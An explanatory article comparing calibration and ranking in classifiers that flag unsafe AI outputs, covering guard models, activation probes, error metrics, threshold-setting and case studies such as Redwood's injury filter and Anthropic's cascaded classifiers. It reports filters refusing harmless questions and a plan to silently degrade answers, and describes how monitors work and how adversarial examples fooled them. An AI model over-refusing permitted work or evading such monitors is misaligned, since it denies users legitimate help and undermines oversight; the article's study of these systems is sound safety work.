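# Calibration and ranking in classifiers that flag unsafe AI outputs

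## What a flagging classifier reports and how its scores are judged

Companies that offer large language models to the public use classifiers to detect harmful content, such as instructions for making a weapon or code for breaking into a computer network. A classifier reads the user's request, the model's answer, or both, and gives the text a score between 0 and 1, where a higher score means harm is more likely. The developer picks a threshold, and the system flags every output that scores at or above it. Developers usually combine classifiers with other defences. OpenAI, for example, also trains its models to refuse harmful requests and detects abuse offline.

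The score looks like a probability, and one way to judge it is to check whether 40% of the outputs that score 0.40 are harmful. Another is to check only whether harmful outputs score higher than harmless ones. A classifier can pass either test and fail the other. How much a failure matters depends on how the developer uses the scores, for example to cut off an answer mid-sentence or to choose which conversations a person should read.

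### Where the score comes from

A *guard model* is a language model that a developer has trained or prompted to label text as safe or unsafe. In *Llama Guard*, Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023) at Meta introduced a design that later guard models followed. They fine-tuned a seven-billion-parameter model to read a list of forbidden categories and a conversation, then write "safe" or "unsafe" as its first token (the unit of text a language model reads and writes, either a word or part of one). The same model can assess either the user's prompt or the assistant's response, depending on the instruction.

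Before a language model writes a token, it computes a number called a logit for every token in its vocabulary, and the logits determine how probable each token is. To get a score, as Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of LLM-Based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, explain, one keeps only the logits z of the two label tokens and rescales them so that their probabilities add up to one:

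score = exp(z_unsafe) / (exp(z_unsafe) + exp(z_safe))

Suppose the guard gives "unsafe" a probability of 6%, "safe" 54%, and all other tokens together 40%. The score is 0.06 / (0.06 + 0.54) = 0.10. A guard that prints only the more likely label would print "safe" here, and also at a score of 0.45. *ShieldGemma* (ShieldGemma Team, Google, 2024) counts this as a limitation of guards that report only a label, since their users cannot choose their own threshold. Its formula uses the tokens "Yes" and "No" and adds two settings, a temperature that stretches or compresses the scores and a constant that pulls them towards one half. The team's tests used neutral values for both settings, which reduce the formula to the one above.

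An *activation probe* does without a second language model. While the watched model processes a text, it computes a long list of numbers for each token at each of its layers, its activations, and the probe is a small classifier that reads them. The simplest kind appears in Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, a paper from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. The probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight, sums the products, adds a constant b, and squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1 with the sigmoid function σ(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x)):

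score at token t = σ(w · a_t + b)

A probe uses activations that the model computes anyway, so it adds almost no computation. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind tested probes on prompts that ask for help with cyberattacks. Their best probes performed about as well as classifiers built on full language models, using less than one ten-thousandth of the computation.

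A probe gives a value for every token, and the designer must choose how to combine them into one score. Averaging over a whole text dilutes a few harmful lines in a long document, while taking the maximum can cause a harmless text to be flagged because of one outlying token. Cunningham and colleagues average over a short sliding window during training, so that only a sustained run of suspicious tokens counts. Kramár and colleagues take maxima in one of their proposed designs because they were concerned about attacks hidden in long inputs.

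These procedures do not guarantee that outputs scored 0.10 are harmful one time in ten. Rudner and Toner (2024), in *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, attribute the problem to training, which optimises for accurate outputs, so a score of 99.9% is not necessarily more trustworthy than one of 95%. The mix of training examples can also make scores misleading. Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Reconstructed*, trained a guard on 40,000 examples, half of them unsafe, and they convert its output into a probability by assuming that safe and unsafe texts are equally common. A text equally typical of both classes then gets 0.50, but if only one output in a hundred is harmful, it should get 0.01.

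### What happens to a flagged output

A flag can stop an answer while the model is still writing it. Alibaba's *Stream Qwen3Guard*, described in the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), labels each token as safe, unsafe or potentially controversial as it arrives, so the surrounding system can stop the answer immediately. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), probes monitor the activations of the two larger GPT-5.6 models in high-risk uses. When the activations suggest that harmful content is coming, the system pauses the text on the user's screen while a separate check decides whether to block the answer or let it resume. Users who do not want to wait may be offered a retry on a faster, less capable model, to which OpenAI does not apply this extra check.

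In other systems, a flag only sends the output to a better classifier that uses more compute. Cunningham and colleagues built a cascade in which a lightweight first stage passed about 10% of traffic to a stronger second stage. A false flag at the first stage uses some computing time but users don't notice it, so the threshold can be low. Their final system, which has a probe in front, flagged 0.05% of production traffic. Kramár and colleagues set two thresholds on a single probe. They let low scores pass, flag high ones, and send the rest, about 8% of cases in one configuration, to a language model.

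Flags can also feed a queue for human reviewers. In *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*, Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) have Claude assess each of its conversations after it responds and assign a priority for review. The assessment doesn't block anything by itself (Business Today, *Anthropic explains how Claude flags conversations that may involve harmful activity*). On Claude Fable 5, it flags 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier flags, and 94% of the high-priority ones, while wrongly flagging 1% of the rest. These figures measure agreement with the other classifier, so they don't account for harm that both miss. Repeated flags may also have consequences for users. OpenAI, for example, reviews accounts that cross set levels of risk and may restrict or ban them.

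### Errors at a threshold, and the ranking behind them

*Recall* is the share of harmful outputs that the classifier flags. The *false-positive rate* (FPR) is the share of harmless outputs that it flags. Each threshold produces one pair of these values, called its *operating point*. Lowering the threshold can raise either value but never reduces it.

Harsh, Sarmah and Pasquali (2026), in *Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models*, unintentionally show how much a guard's rank by recall can depend on its flagging threshold. They ranked 14 guards by recall on 79,331 prompts, and Qwen Guard came first with 84% when its middle label, "controversial", counted as unsafe. Their figures imply an FPR of about 46% in that case. If "controversial" counts as safe, the same model's recall drops to 47%, its implied FPR drops to about 7%, and it falls to tenth place. Ranking guards by recall at whatever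 threshold each happens to use is therefore a poor guide to which one best distinguishes harmful from harmless.

At a given operating point, the share of flagged outputs that are harmful depends on *prevalence*, the share of all outputs that are harmful. In the benchmark of Harsh and colleagues, 54.7% of the prompts are unsafe. OpenAI forecast that about 8.6 in every 100,000 conversation turns with its model GPT-5.6 Sol would violate its harassment policy. At an FPR of 46%, roughly 69 of every 100 flagged prompts in the benchmark are harmful; at a prevalence of 1%, fewer than 2 would be. Ordinary traffic is probably easier to clear than the benchmark's harmless prompts, which all come from a collection made for research on toxic language, but low prevalence still accounts for most of this drop.

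One small invented example illustrates all the measures. A classifier has scored 100,000 outputs, of which 1,000 are harmful, so the prevalence is 1%. It gives only four different scores, which keeps the arithmetic short.

| Score | Outputs | Harmful | Share harmful | Recall with threshold here | FPR with threshold here |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 96,000 | 48 | 0.05% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.20 | 3,000 | 150 | 5% | 95.2% | 3.08% |
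| 0.30 | 400 | 262 | 65.5% | 80.2% | 0.20% |
| 0.40 | 600 | 540 | 90% | 54.0% | 0.06% |

At a threshold of 0.30, the classifier flags 1,000 outputs, 802 of them harmful, which many developers would be glad to have. It flags nothing at 0.50. A guard that prints the likelier of its two labels is in effect using the 0.50 threshold, so anyone who saw only the labels would conclude that this classifier can't detect harmful outputs.

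The *AUROC*, or area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures the ranking without fixing a threshold. The curve plots recall against FPR as the threshold moves, and the area under it equals the chance that a randomly chosen harmful output scores above a randomly chosen harmless one, with ties counting half. In the example, a harmful output at 0.40 outscores 98,940 of the 99,000 harmless outputs and ties with the other 60, so its chance is 99.97%. The chance is 99.87% at 0.30, 98.36% at 0.20 and 48.46% at 0.10. The average of these chances, weighted by the number of harmful outputs in each bin, gives an AUROC of 0.972. A perfect ranking would score 1 and guessing 0.5, so this ranking is good overall, but an average over all thresholds can hide weakness at the few that a developer would use.

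### Calibration and the error that summarises it

Scores are *calibrated* if, among outputs scored p, a share p is harmful. This is usually shown with a *reliability diagram*, which groups outputs into bins by score and plots a point for each bin, with the score on the horizontal axis and the observed share of harmful outputs on the vertical axis. If the scores are calibrated, the points lie on the diagonal.

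The example classifier's four points lie far from the diagonal. At a score of 0.10, only one output in 2,000 is harmful, so the point is almost at zero. At 0.20 the frequency is 0.05, still well below the diagonal. The line then rises steeply and crosses the diagonal, reaching 0.655 at a score of 0.30 and 0.90 at a score of 0.40. The scores span 30 percentage points, while the frequencies span almost 90. Scores like these, too high at the bottom and too low at the top, are *under-confident*. An *over-confident* classifier's scores are more extreme than the frequencies, so its line is flatter than the diagonal.

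To reduce the diagram to one number, researchers mostly use the *expected calibration error*, or ECE. With N outputs in total, n_b outputs in bin b, an average score s_b in that bin and an observed frequency of harm f_b, it is

ECE = Σ_b (n_b / N) × |f_b − s_b|

The four bins contribute as follows:

- score 0.10: 0.96 × 0.0995 = 0.0955
- score 0.20: 0.03 × 0.15 = 0.0045
- score 0.30: 0.004 × 0.355 = 0.0014
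- score 0.40: 0.006 × 0.50 = 0.0030

The sum is 0.104, an ECE of 10.4%. More than nine tenths of it comes from the lowest bin, while the two highest bins, which hold 802 of the 1,000 harmful outputs, contribute about 4%. The formula weights each bin by its size and harmful outputs are rare, so the ECE almost entirely reflects how the classifier scores harmless ones.

A low ECE can hide large errors in the scores of the most harmful outputs. Suppose an engineer corrects only the lowest score, from 0.10 to 0.0005. The ECE falls to 0.9%, even though outputs that are harmful nine times in ten still have a score of 0.40. Correcting only the top score, from 0.40 to 0.90, barely lowers the ECE, to 10.1%. Halving every score lowers it to 5.5%, even though the scores of the mostly harmful bins become less accurate, because the scores of the far more numerous harmless outputs move closer to zero. The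 AUROC stays at 0.972 throughout, since none of these changes alters the order of the scores.

The ECE also doesn't show whether a classifier is over-confident or under-confident. Every guard that Liu and colleagues tested had an average ECE above 10%, much like the example, but they mainly found over-confidence.

### Confidence in harm and confidence in the label

The formula above compares scores with the frequency of harm. Much of the literature, including the paper by Liu and colleagues, uses the name ECE for a different quantity. In that version, the classifier first assigns a label, "unsafe" if the score is at least 0.5 and "safe" otherwise. Its confidence is the probability it gives to that label, so a score of 0.40 becomes 60% confidence in "safe". The ECE then averages the gap between this confidence and the share of labels that are correct.

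The 600 outputs in the top bin have a score of 0.40, but 90% of them are harmful. As a probability of harm, the score is therefore far too low. As confidence in a label, the same score means 60% confidence in "safe", a label that is right for only 10% of them, so the classifier is badly over-confident. Both descriptions are correct, so a guard described as over-confident may raise too few alarms rather than too many.

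Both versions give 10.4% in the example because every score is below 0.5, so the gaps only change sign. The two can differ when scores fall on both sides of 0.5. For instance, a classifier might give 100 harmless outputs a score of 0.10 and another 100 outputs, 80 of them harmful, a score of 0.90. Measured against harm, each group's score is 10 points too high, so the ECE is 10%. Measured by label, all 200 outputs have 90% confidence and fall in the same bin. The labels are correct for all of the first group and 80% of the second, which averages to 90%, so the two groups' errors cancel and the ECE is zero.

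Rudner and Toner use calibration in two senses. Their curves plot confidence against the chance that a prediction is correct, while their worked example concerns the share of eye scans that show disease. In that example, a doctor treats a 0.1% chance of disease differently from a 30% chance, even though the label is "healthy" both times. A developer deciding what to do with a suspicious output likewise needs the probability that the output is harmful.

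### Calibrated and useless

A classifier that gives every output a score of 0.01 is perfectly calibrated on the example data, because 1% of the 100,000 outputs are harmful. Its reliability diagram is a single point on the diagonal. Its ECE is zero in both versions, since its 99% confidence in "safe" is also justified. But every harmful output ties with every harmless one, so the AUROC is 0.5 and any threshold flags either everything or nothing. The four-bin classifier has an ECE of 10.4%, yet it would catch 802 harmful outputs with 198 false alarms. Good calibration is therefore no evidence of good ranking, or vice versa.

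Engineers also use the word "calibrated" for thresholds, which causes confusion. Cunningham and colleagues write that they "calibrated classifier thresholds" to a refusal rate of 0.1% on WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. They looked for the cut-off that would produce this rate, which works equally well whether or not the scores are sensible probabilities. *ProbGuard* (2026) uses the word for scores that match frequencies. Its guard reads the beginning of an answer and estimates the probability that the finished answer will be unsafe, using training targets that come from sampling many continuations of the same beginning. Finding a cut-off is better called setting the threshold, with "calibrated" reserved for the sense *ProbGuard* uses. With its threshold at 0.30, the four-bin classifier flags exactly 1% of all outputs, so an engineer could truthfully report a threshold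 "calibrated" to a 1% flag rate even though the top score is wrong by 50 percentage points.

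## The case that a good ranking is enough

A developer who uses a classifier as a filter only has to decide whether to flag each output or let it pass. The scores only have to rank the outputs correctly, because the filter treats everything above the threshold alike. On this view, the only thing wrong with the under-confident classifier in the four-bin example is its threshold, which the developer can fix by lowering it. At 0.50, the classifier catches none of the harmful outputs. At 0.25, it catches 80.2% of them and flags 0.2% of the harmless ones. At 0.15, it catches 95.2% of the harmful outputs and flags 3.1% of the harmless ones.

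### Rescaling the scores leaves the filter unchanged

Suppose an engineer passes every score s through a strictly increasing function g, so that a higher score always stays higher. Then, for any threshold t,

s ≥ t exactly when g(s) ≥ g(t)

The threshold g(t) on the new scores therefore flags the same outputs as t did on the old ones. Conversely, for any threshold on the new scores, the lowest old score among the flagged outputs is an equivalent threshold on the old scale. Both sets of scores offer the same operating points, so they have the same AUROC.

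Recalibration is often a function of this kind. Let g replace the example's four scores with the observed frequencies, so that 0.10, 0.20, 0.30 and 0.40 become 0.0005, 0.05, 0.655 and 0.90. The ECE falls from 10.4% to zero. A threshold of 0.50, which used to catch nothing, now gives 80.2% recall at an FPR of 0.2%. The engineer could have got the same result by keeping the old scores and lowering the threshold to 0.25.

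Applying a strictly increasing function to a classifier's scores can't repair a bad ranking. If a harmless question scores above a request for a weapon, it will still score higher afterward, and only a better classifier can correct the order.

The argument only works if g is *strictly* increasing. If g sends both 0.20 and 0.30 to 0.25, no threshold can separate those two bins, and the operating point with 80.2% recall is no longer available. An engineer who rescales the scores must also rescale the threshold, or the flags will change even though the ranking has not.

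### The most recall for a given number of false alarms

The ranking offers many operating points, and the developer has to pick one. The *Neyman–Pearson rule*, which the statisticians Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson worked out for hypothesis tests in the 1930s, is to fix the highest tolerable FPR, α, and then get as much recall as possible:

maximise recall, subject to FPR ≤ α

Neyman and Pearson also proved which cases such a rule should pick. For an output x, compare how common it is among harmful outputs with how common it is among harmless ones:

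L(x) = P(x | harmful) / P(x | harmless)

This *likelihood ratio* is the recall gained per unit increase in FPR. The best filter flags outputs in descending order of the ratio until its FPR reaches α. In the four-bin example, the ratio is about 891 at a score of 0.40, 188 at 0.30, 5.2 at 0.20 and 0.05 at 0.10. The ratio falls as the score falls, so a threshold on the score is the best possible way to filter these four groups.

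A threshold of 0.30 uses only 0.2 percentage points of a 1% cap. To use the rest, the rule also flags a random 28% of the outputs scored 0.20, which raises recall from 80.2% to 84.4%. Real classifiers seldom give thousands of outputs the same score, so this random selection is seldom necessary.

The likelihood ratio and the probability of harm rank outputs identically. If π is the prevalence, then

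P(harmful | x) = πL(x) / (πL(x) + 1 − π)

and the right-hand side rises with L(x) whatever π is. So even a filter that knew the true probability of harm for every output would use only the order of those probabilities. Prevalence doesn't enter the rule at all. Suppose harmful outputs rose from 1% to 10% of traffic, with no change in what harmful and harmless texts look like. A calibrated score of 0.655 would have to become 0.954 to stay calibrated, while recall and FPR at the old threshold would not change.

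### Reviewing from the top of the list

Human reviewers can usually read only a limited number of outputs. A team that can read k outputs a day should read the k with the highest scores. Any other selection leaves out an output that is more likely to be harmful than one it includes, and swapping the two raises the expected number of harmful outputs found. If every harmful output is equally worth finding, the team needs to know only which outputs are more likely to be harmful, not how likely each one is. In the example, a team that reads 600 outputs finds 540 harmful ones, and a team that reads 1,000 finds 802. A team with time for 800 would read everything scored 0.40, draw 200 of the 400 outputs scored 0.30 at random, and find about 671.

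*"You" Is Not Toxic* (2026), which uses language models to label web comments as toxic, applies a similar rule. In one set-up, it multiplies the known share of toxic comments by the number of comments and flags that many from the top of the list, breaking ties at random. Since the number of flags equals the number of toxic comments, there are as many false alarms as misses. In the four-bin example, the same rule flags 1,000 outputs, with 198 false alarms and 198 misses.

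Anthropic's self-assessment system gives reviewers a list of this kind. Zhang and colleagues describe each assessment as giving a priority for review, the type of harm, whether Claude refused, and a one-sentence explanation. An assessment takes little extra computation, because the model has already processed the conversation and the intermediate results are still in memory. According to Business Today, the system covers a large portion of Claude's traffic, and users don't see the assessments.

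Reviewers can work down from the highest priority without knowing what share of conversations at each level is harmful. The order matters because the system's 1% false positive rate yields 10,000 false flags per million harmless conversations, far more than a small team could read. The 94% recall among high-priority conversations is therefore a better guide to what reviewers will miss than the overall 78%. Measuring agreement with a stronger classifier probably understates how well the system works, because a correct flag that the stronger classifier missed counts as a false positive. Zhang and colleagues report that since June the system has revealed large-scale misuse that other methods had not identified.

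Some queues of flagged transcripts are short enough to read in full. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a retrospective search through exchanges that about 50,000 contractors had with Anthropic's models. Claude Sonnet 5 marked 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Anthropic excluded traffic from its own staff and from authorised testers, and staff read all 62 that remained. They would have read a transcript whether its chance of being harmful was 5% or 50%.

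### Redwood Research's injury filter

An early experiment shows that a developer can filter a model's outputs using scores that are not accurate probabilities. In 2021 Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, set out to build a story-writing model that would never describe anyone getting injured. A language model continued passages of fan fiction, a classifier scored each continuation for injury, and the system generated new continuations until one scored below the threshold. In *Redwood Research's current project* (2021), Shlegeris described an early version whose threshold was a "10% chance of injury". He warned that the classifier was "extremely uncalibrated" and that the real chance at that score was much lower.

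*Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) describes the classifiers that the team built next. The team's training choices would push scores above the real frequency of injurious text. They picked stories likely to contain injuries, repeated the injurious examples up to five times, and counted "unsure" labels as injurious. Even before the repetition, 10% of the initial training examples were injurious, compared with 2.4% of the test set.

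They set the threshold based on the quality of the filtered text. Contractors chose the better continuation in each pair, and a tie counted as half a win for each. The team used these choices to estimate how often readers would prefer the filtered text to the unfiltered text at each possible threshold. A rate of 50% would mean that the filter did not reduce quality. The team took the lowest threshold at which the 95% confidence interval for this rate stayed above 48%. This is close to the Neyman–Pearson rule, except that it caps lost quality instead of FPR.

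The thresholds were between 0.174% and 0.208%. If the scores were probabilities, a threshold of 0.174% would reject any sentence with more than a 1-in-575 chance of describing an injury. The team then tested four versions of the classifier on 100,033 new snippets, of which 2,447 were injurious. Each version after the first was trained on additional examples that people or software wrote to fool the classifier.

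| Training data | Threshold | Injurious snippets missed | FPR | Readers preferring filtered text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stories only | 0.174% | 2 | 25.5% | 49.3% |
| Plus deceptive examples written by hand | 0.208% | 3 | 27.0% | 49.6% |
| Plus automatic paraphrases of these | 0.174% | 2 | 27.8% | 49.2% |
| Plus deceptive examples written with a software tool | 0.18% | 2 | 24.5% | 49.4% |

The false positive rate of 25% did little harm here because the model could write another sentence, though the same rate would make most filters unusable. The filter rejected 50–60% of the model's proposed continuations, so each accepted one took 2 to 2.5 attempts on average.

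For the version trained only on stories, the counts imply that about 9% of rejected snippets and roughly one in 36,000 accepted snippets were injurious. A safety team would care most about the second figure, and Redwood could get it by counting labelled snippets, whether or not the scores were calibrated.

Stories were an easy case, though. Shlegeris noted that fewer than 1% of random fan-fiction excerpts are at all likely to continue with an injury, so a quality comparison on such excerpts mostly covers cases where the filter has little to reject. Ziegler and colleagues attribute much of the reliability to the very strict thresholds and do not settle whether other, more open-ended tasks would allow such thresholds. Contractors still managed to fool the classifiers after the extra training, although it took them longer.

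### How Anthropic sets thresholds in Constitutional Classifiers++

A company that blocks a chatbot's answers can tolerate fewer false alarms than Redwood could, because users see the refusals. Cunningham and colleagues developed Constitutional Classifiers++ to guard against requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They set most of their test systems to flag 0.1% of WildChat, then compared how many of about 7,000 recorded exchanges from attempted attacks each system failed to stop. Ordinary chats rarely concern such weapons, so the 0.1% is in effect a cap on FPR. This is Neyman and Pearson's method, though the paper doesn't mention them.

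The two-stage version has a threshold for each stage. The team set the first to catch the vast majority of the attacks in their internal data and accepted the resulting false alarms. They set the second at the usual 0.1% flag rate on WildChat. In its summary of the paper, Anthropic compares the arrangement to passing a doubtful request to a manager.

The team tried out the production system on a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 from December 2025. The probe in front sent about 5.5% of exchanges to a second classifier, which the team had fine-tuned from the smaller model Claude Haiku 4.5. The system then combined the logits of the two, meaning the values before the sigmoid function turns them into scores between 0 and 1:

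z_final = 0.55 × z_probe + 0.45 × z_classifier

The final flag rate was 0.05%, so about 99 in every 100 escalated exchanges passed. An earlier generation had refused 0.38% of production traffic. The new system also used about one fortieth as much computation as the team's single large classifier, which read every exchange.

The paper defines the 0.05% as the share of all queries refused, while Anthropic's summary calls it the refusal rate on harmless queries. The difference hardly matters when harm is rare. False alarms can't outnumber flags, so

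FPR ≤ flag rate / (1 − prevalence)

and at a prevalence of 1%, a flag rate of 0.05% means an FPR of at most 0.0505%.

In one training decision, Cunningham and colleagues gave up a well-calibrated forecast to get a better filter. Suppose two exchanges begin with the same harmless text and only one later turns harmful. Ordinary training would push the probe towards a score of 0.5 throughout the shared beginning. That is the correct forecast of how the exchange will end, and the kind that *ProbGuard* aims to produce. But a streaming filter can stop an answer at any token, so a high score on a harmless beginning risks cutting off a harmless answer. Cunningham and colleagues therefore changed the training objective to put most of the weight on the tokens the probe scores highest, which lets the score stay low until something harmful appears. At the same flag rate on WildChat, a probe without this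 change and without averaging over neighbouring tokens let through the most attacks.

The formula that mixes the two logits needs more than a ranking from each part. Rescaling the final score doesn't change the ranking, but rescaling one part before mixing can. Suppose exchange A gets 2 from the probe and −1 from the classifier, while exchange B gets 0 and 2. The combined values are 0.65 for A and 0.90 for B, so B ranks higher. Doubling all the probe's logits leaves the probe's own ranking unchanged, but it raises A's combined value to 1.75, above B's 0.90.

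Defenders of ranking can reply that combining scores requires suitable weights, which a developer can find by trial. Cunningham and colleagues tested such mixtures and chose the weights that let through the fewest attacks. For the probe and the small classifier, equal weights were close to the best. The researchers chose the weights on the same data they used to report the results, which makes the mixtures look slightly better than they are.

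### Placing the threshold takes labelled data

A ranking doesn't include a threshold, and Redwood would have been unlikely to guess 0.174%. It had to pay people to compare texts before it could choose that threshold, and then to label the test snippets to find out how well the threshold worked.

The cap on false alarms is easy to check because, when harm is rare, the flag rate on ordinary traffic is roughly an upper bound on the FPR, and a developer can measure that rate without labelling anything. The sample has to resemble the traffic that the filter will process. Anthropic set the thresholds of its test systems on WildChat with a target of 0.1%, and the systems refused between 0.036% and 0.073% of production queries.

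Measuring recall takes much more labelling. Ziegler and colleagues had each of their 100,033 test snippets labelled twice, with a third label where the first two disagreed. They needed more than 200,000 judgements to find 2,447 injurious snippets. Harassment is far rarer in OpenAI's forecast for GPT-5.6 Sol, at 8.6 turns in 100,000, so a random sample would need about 28 million turns to contain as many positive cases. Even with Redwood's large sample, the estimate is uncertain. Two misses in 2,447 is a rate of 0.08%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.01% to 0.3%, which is too wide to distinguish the classifier that missed three snippets from those that missed two.

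Developers can avoid most of this labelling by collecting attacks, as Anthropic did. They then measure recall only on the attacks they collected, and recall on later attacks may be higher or lower.

The need for labelled outputs doesn't favour calibrated probabilities, because a developer still has to label some outputs scored 0.40 to learn that nine in ten of them are harmful. A ranking can also help the developer choose which outputs to label. Shlegeris advises checking those that only just pass the threshold. If a filter accepts continuations that it rates at least 99% likely to be safe, he argues, errors should be nine times as common among those rated 99.1% as among those rated 99.9%. The factor of nine assumes calibrated scores, but the advice to check near the threshold requires only a good ranking.

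### Cautious thresholds and harmless users

It was acceptable for Redwood's filter to reject a quarter of all harmless sentences because nobody was waiting for a particular one. In a public chatbot, each false alarm affects a user. A service that receives ten million queries a day and flags 0.05% of them flags 5,000 a day, and if serious attacks are rare, most of those 5,000 queries come from users who have done nothing wrong.

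Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with particularly cautious filters. The model had the hacking abilities of Claude Mythos, which Anthropic had kept from the general public. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen* (2026) reports that when its writer asked Fable 5 "What is protein?" a day after the release, the filters sent the question to a less capable model. By the time the article appeared, Fable 5 answered the question normally, and Anthropic said it was working to make such false positives rarer.

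Most of the anger that week was about Anthropic's plan to secretly weaken Fable 5's answers to people who seemed to be developing frontier language models. Critics objected above all to the secrecy, and the company soon promised to show users when it switched them to another model. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* (2026) records the change in a June 11 update. The episode also matters for setting thresholds, because users can't report false alarms they can't see. A developer that degrades answers silently therefore loses one of its few sources of information about its false positive rate.

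Suppose a classifier wrongly flags a harmless question about protein and scores it above some real requests for help with a weapon. Calibrating the scores with any strictly increasing function would preserve that order, so a threshold high enough to let the question through would also let those requests through. Reducing false alarms at the same recall would require a better ranking.

However, the ranking doesn't determine where Anthropic should set the threshold for flagging. Redwood accepted a preference rate of 48%, and Cunningham and colleagues accepted a flag rate of 0.1%, but neither number came from the order of the scores. Someone had to judge how much inconvenience to harmless users was worth accepting to stop one more harmful answer.

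## The case that scores must be calibrated probabilities

If a classifier's scores are true probabilities, a developer who can quantify how bad false alarms and missed harms are can calculate the threshold for flagging an output. The case for calibration rests on this calculation and on decisions that no single fixed threshold can handle.

### The threshold that follows from the costs

Suppose that flagging a harmless output costs C_false, letting a harmful one through costs C_miss, and correct decisions cost nothing. If an output has probability p of being harmful, flagging it costs (1 − p) × C_false on average, and letting it pass costs p × C_miss. Flagging is the cheaper choice when

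p > C_false / (C_false + C_miss)

Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, derives a general form of this rule that also allows correct decisions to have costs. Under the rule, treating a case as harmful can make sense even when it is probably harmless. Elkan's example is a bank that declines a large card payment that is most likely legitimate.

If a miss is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 1/21, or 4.8%. In the four-bin example, the observed frequencies of harm are 0.05%, 5%, 65.5% and 90%, so the filter flags the top three bins. This produces 3,048 false alarms and 48 misses, for a total loss of 4,008 if each false alarm counts as 1 and each miss as 20. Applying the same threshold to the raw scores would flag everything, because even the lowest score, 0.10, is above 0.048. The loss would then be 99,000, compared with 20,000 for no filter.

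Defenders of ranking would try each threshold on labelled outputs and keep the one with the lowest total loss. Here that threshold is 0.20 on the raw scores, and it flags exactly the same outputs as the calibrated scores do. Elkan recommends the same procedure for naive Bayes classifiers, simple models whose probability estimates are too close to 0 and 1 but usually rank cases correctly. So for a single decision with stable losses for each kind of error, calibrated scores filter no better than a threshold found by trial.

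The cost rule also requires someone to estimate how much worse a missed weapon recipe is than a false alarm, while a cap on false alarms does not. But the estimate can be rough. In the example, any cost ratio between 19 and 1,999 produces the same flags, because the threshold falls between the frequencies of the two lowest bins.

### When some harms are worse than others

Suppose a reviewer has time to read one more conversation and must choose between two. The first has a 2% chance of a harm of size 1,000, and the second has a 30% chance of a harm of size 10. The expected harms are 20 and 3, so the reviewer should read the first. If the first conversation's chance of harm is actually 0.2%, its expected harm is only 2, and the reviewer should read the second. The classifier ranks the two correctly by probability of harm in both cases, so the reviewer can't choose between them from the ranking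 alone.

In Elkan's example, severity varies continuously with the size of a card payment. Refusing a fraudulent payment is worth $20 to the bank, refusing a legitimate one costs it $20, approving a legitimate one earns 2% of the amount, and approving a fraudulent one loses the full amount. With these figures, the bank should refuse a $100 payment if the probability of fraud is above about 15%, a $1,000 payment above 3.8%, and a $10,000 payment above 2.1%. A bank that ranked payments only by probability of fraud would refuse small suspicious ones before large ones that put far more money at risk.

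A guard may also have more than two possible actions. In *SAGE* (2026), a design for guardrails on high-impact AI systems, the guard can answer normally, give a limited safe answer, refuse and redirect the user, send the case for internal review, or start an incident process that someone outside the system has already authorised. It chooses using separate probabilities for six kinds of harm, including cyberattacks, fraud and harassment, and estimates of severity and how usable the content is. Four thresholds on a single score could divide outputs among the five actions, but a likely insult and an unlikely weapon recipe with the same score would get the same action.

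A separate threshold for each category solves much of this problem. If a false alarm counts as a harm of size 1, the cost rule gives a threshold of about 0.1% for harms of size 1,000 and 9.1% for harms of size 10. A developer can find the matching raw scores by trial in each category, and the resulting filter works as well as one with calibrated scores. This is practical when there are few categories, severity varies little within each one, and each has enough labelled examples. It fails when severity differs from case to case, as with the card payments. It is also awkward when all categories share one team of reviewers, because any change in the team's capacity then changes every threshold.

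Calibration alone doesn't make estimates of expected harm accurate, because they depend just as much on the estimate of severity. A tenfold error in severity disrupts the reviewer's priorities as much as mistaking a probability of 0.2% for 2%. In *How to deal with the case when one class is rare?*, a post from 2001, Elkan describes work with B. Zadrozny on problems where probabilities and costs both vary between cases and must be estimated.

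### When harmful outputs become rarer or more common

Developers often train guards on data in which harmful examples are far more common than in ordinary traffic. Converting the scores to the real prevalence is easiest with odds, which are p / (1 − p). The formula that linked the likelihood ratio L(x) to the probability of harm then becomes

odds of harm = L(x) × π / (1 − π)

where π is the prevalence. If prevalence changes from π to π′ while harmful texts and harmless texts each look the same as before, L(x) stays the same and only the last factor changes. Therefore

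new odds = old odds × [π′ / (1 − π′)] / [π / (1 − π)]

If a classifier is calibrated on data in which half the examples are harmful, a score of 0.9 corresponds to odds of harm of 9 to 1. At a prevalence of 0.1%, the odds for the same score fall to 9 × 0.001 / 0.999 = 0.009, or a probability of about 0.9%. A developer who read the original score as a 90% chance of harm would overestimate the risk by a factor of about 100.

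Elkan proves an equivalent formula and suggests training on balanced data when the eventual prevalence is unknown, then converting the probabilities. Changing the mix of training examples can also build the cost ratio into a classifier. If a miss is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, keeping one harmless example in 20 should make 0.5 the right threshold. Elkan advises against this for naive Bayes classifiers and decision trees because the new mix barely changes what they learn. He recommends training on the data as they are and applying the cost rule to the resulting probabilities.

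The best threshold depends on prevalence. The table shows the weighted error total per 100,000 outputs in the four-bin example, with each miss counted as 20 false alarms.

| Threshold on the raw score | Cost at 1% prevalence | Cost at 0.1% prevalence |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 (flag everything) | 99,000 | 99,900 |
| 0.20 | 4,008 | 3,172 |
| 0.30 | 4,158 | 596 |
| 0.40 | 9,260 | 981 |
| No filter | 20,000 | 2,000 |

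When prevalence falls to 0.1%, keeping the threshold at 0.20 leads to a greater loss than switching the filter off. The odds formula, applied to calibrated scores, shows why. Outputs scored 0.20 are now harmful only 0.5% of the time, well below the 4.8% threshold, while those scored 0.30 are harmful 16% of the time.

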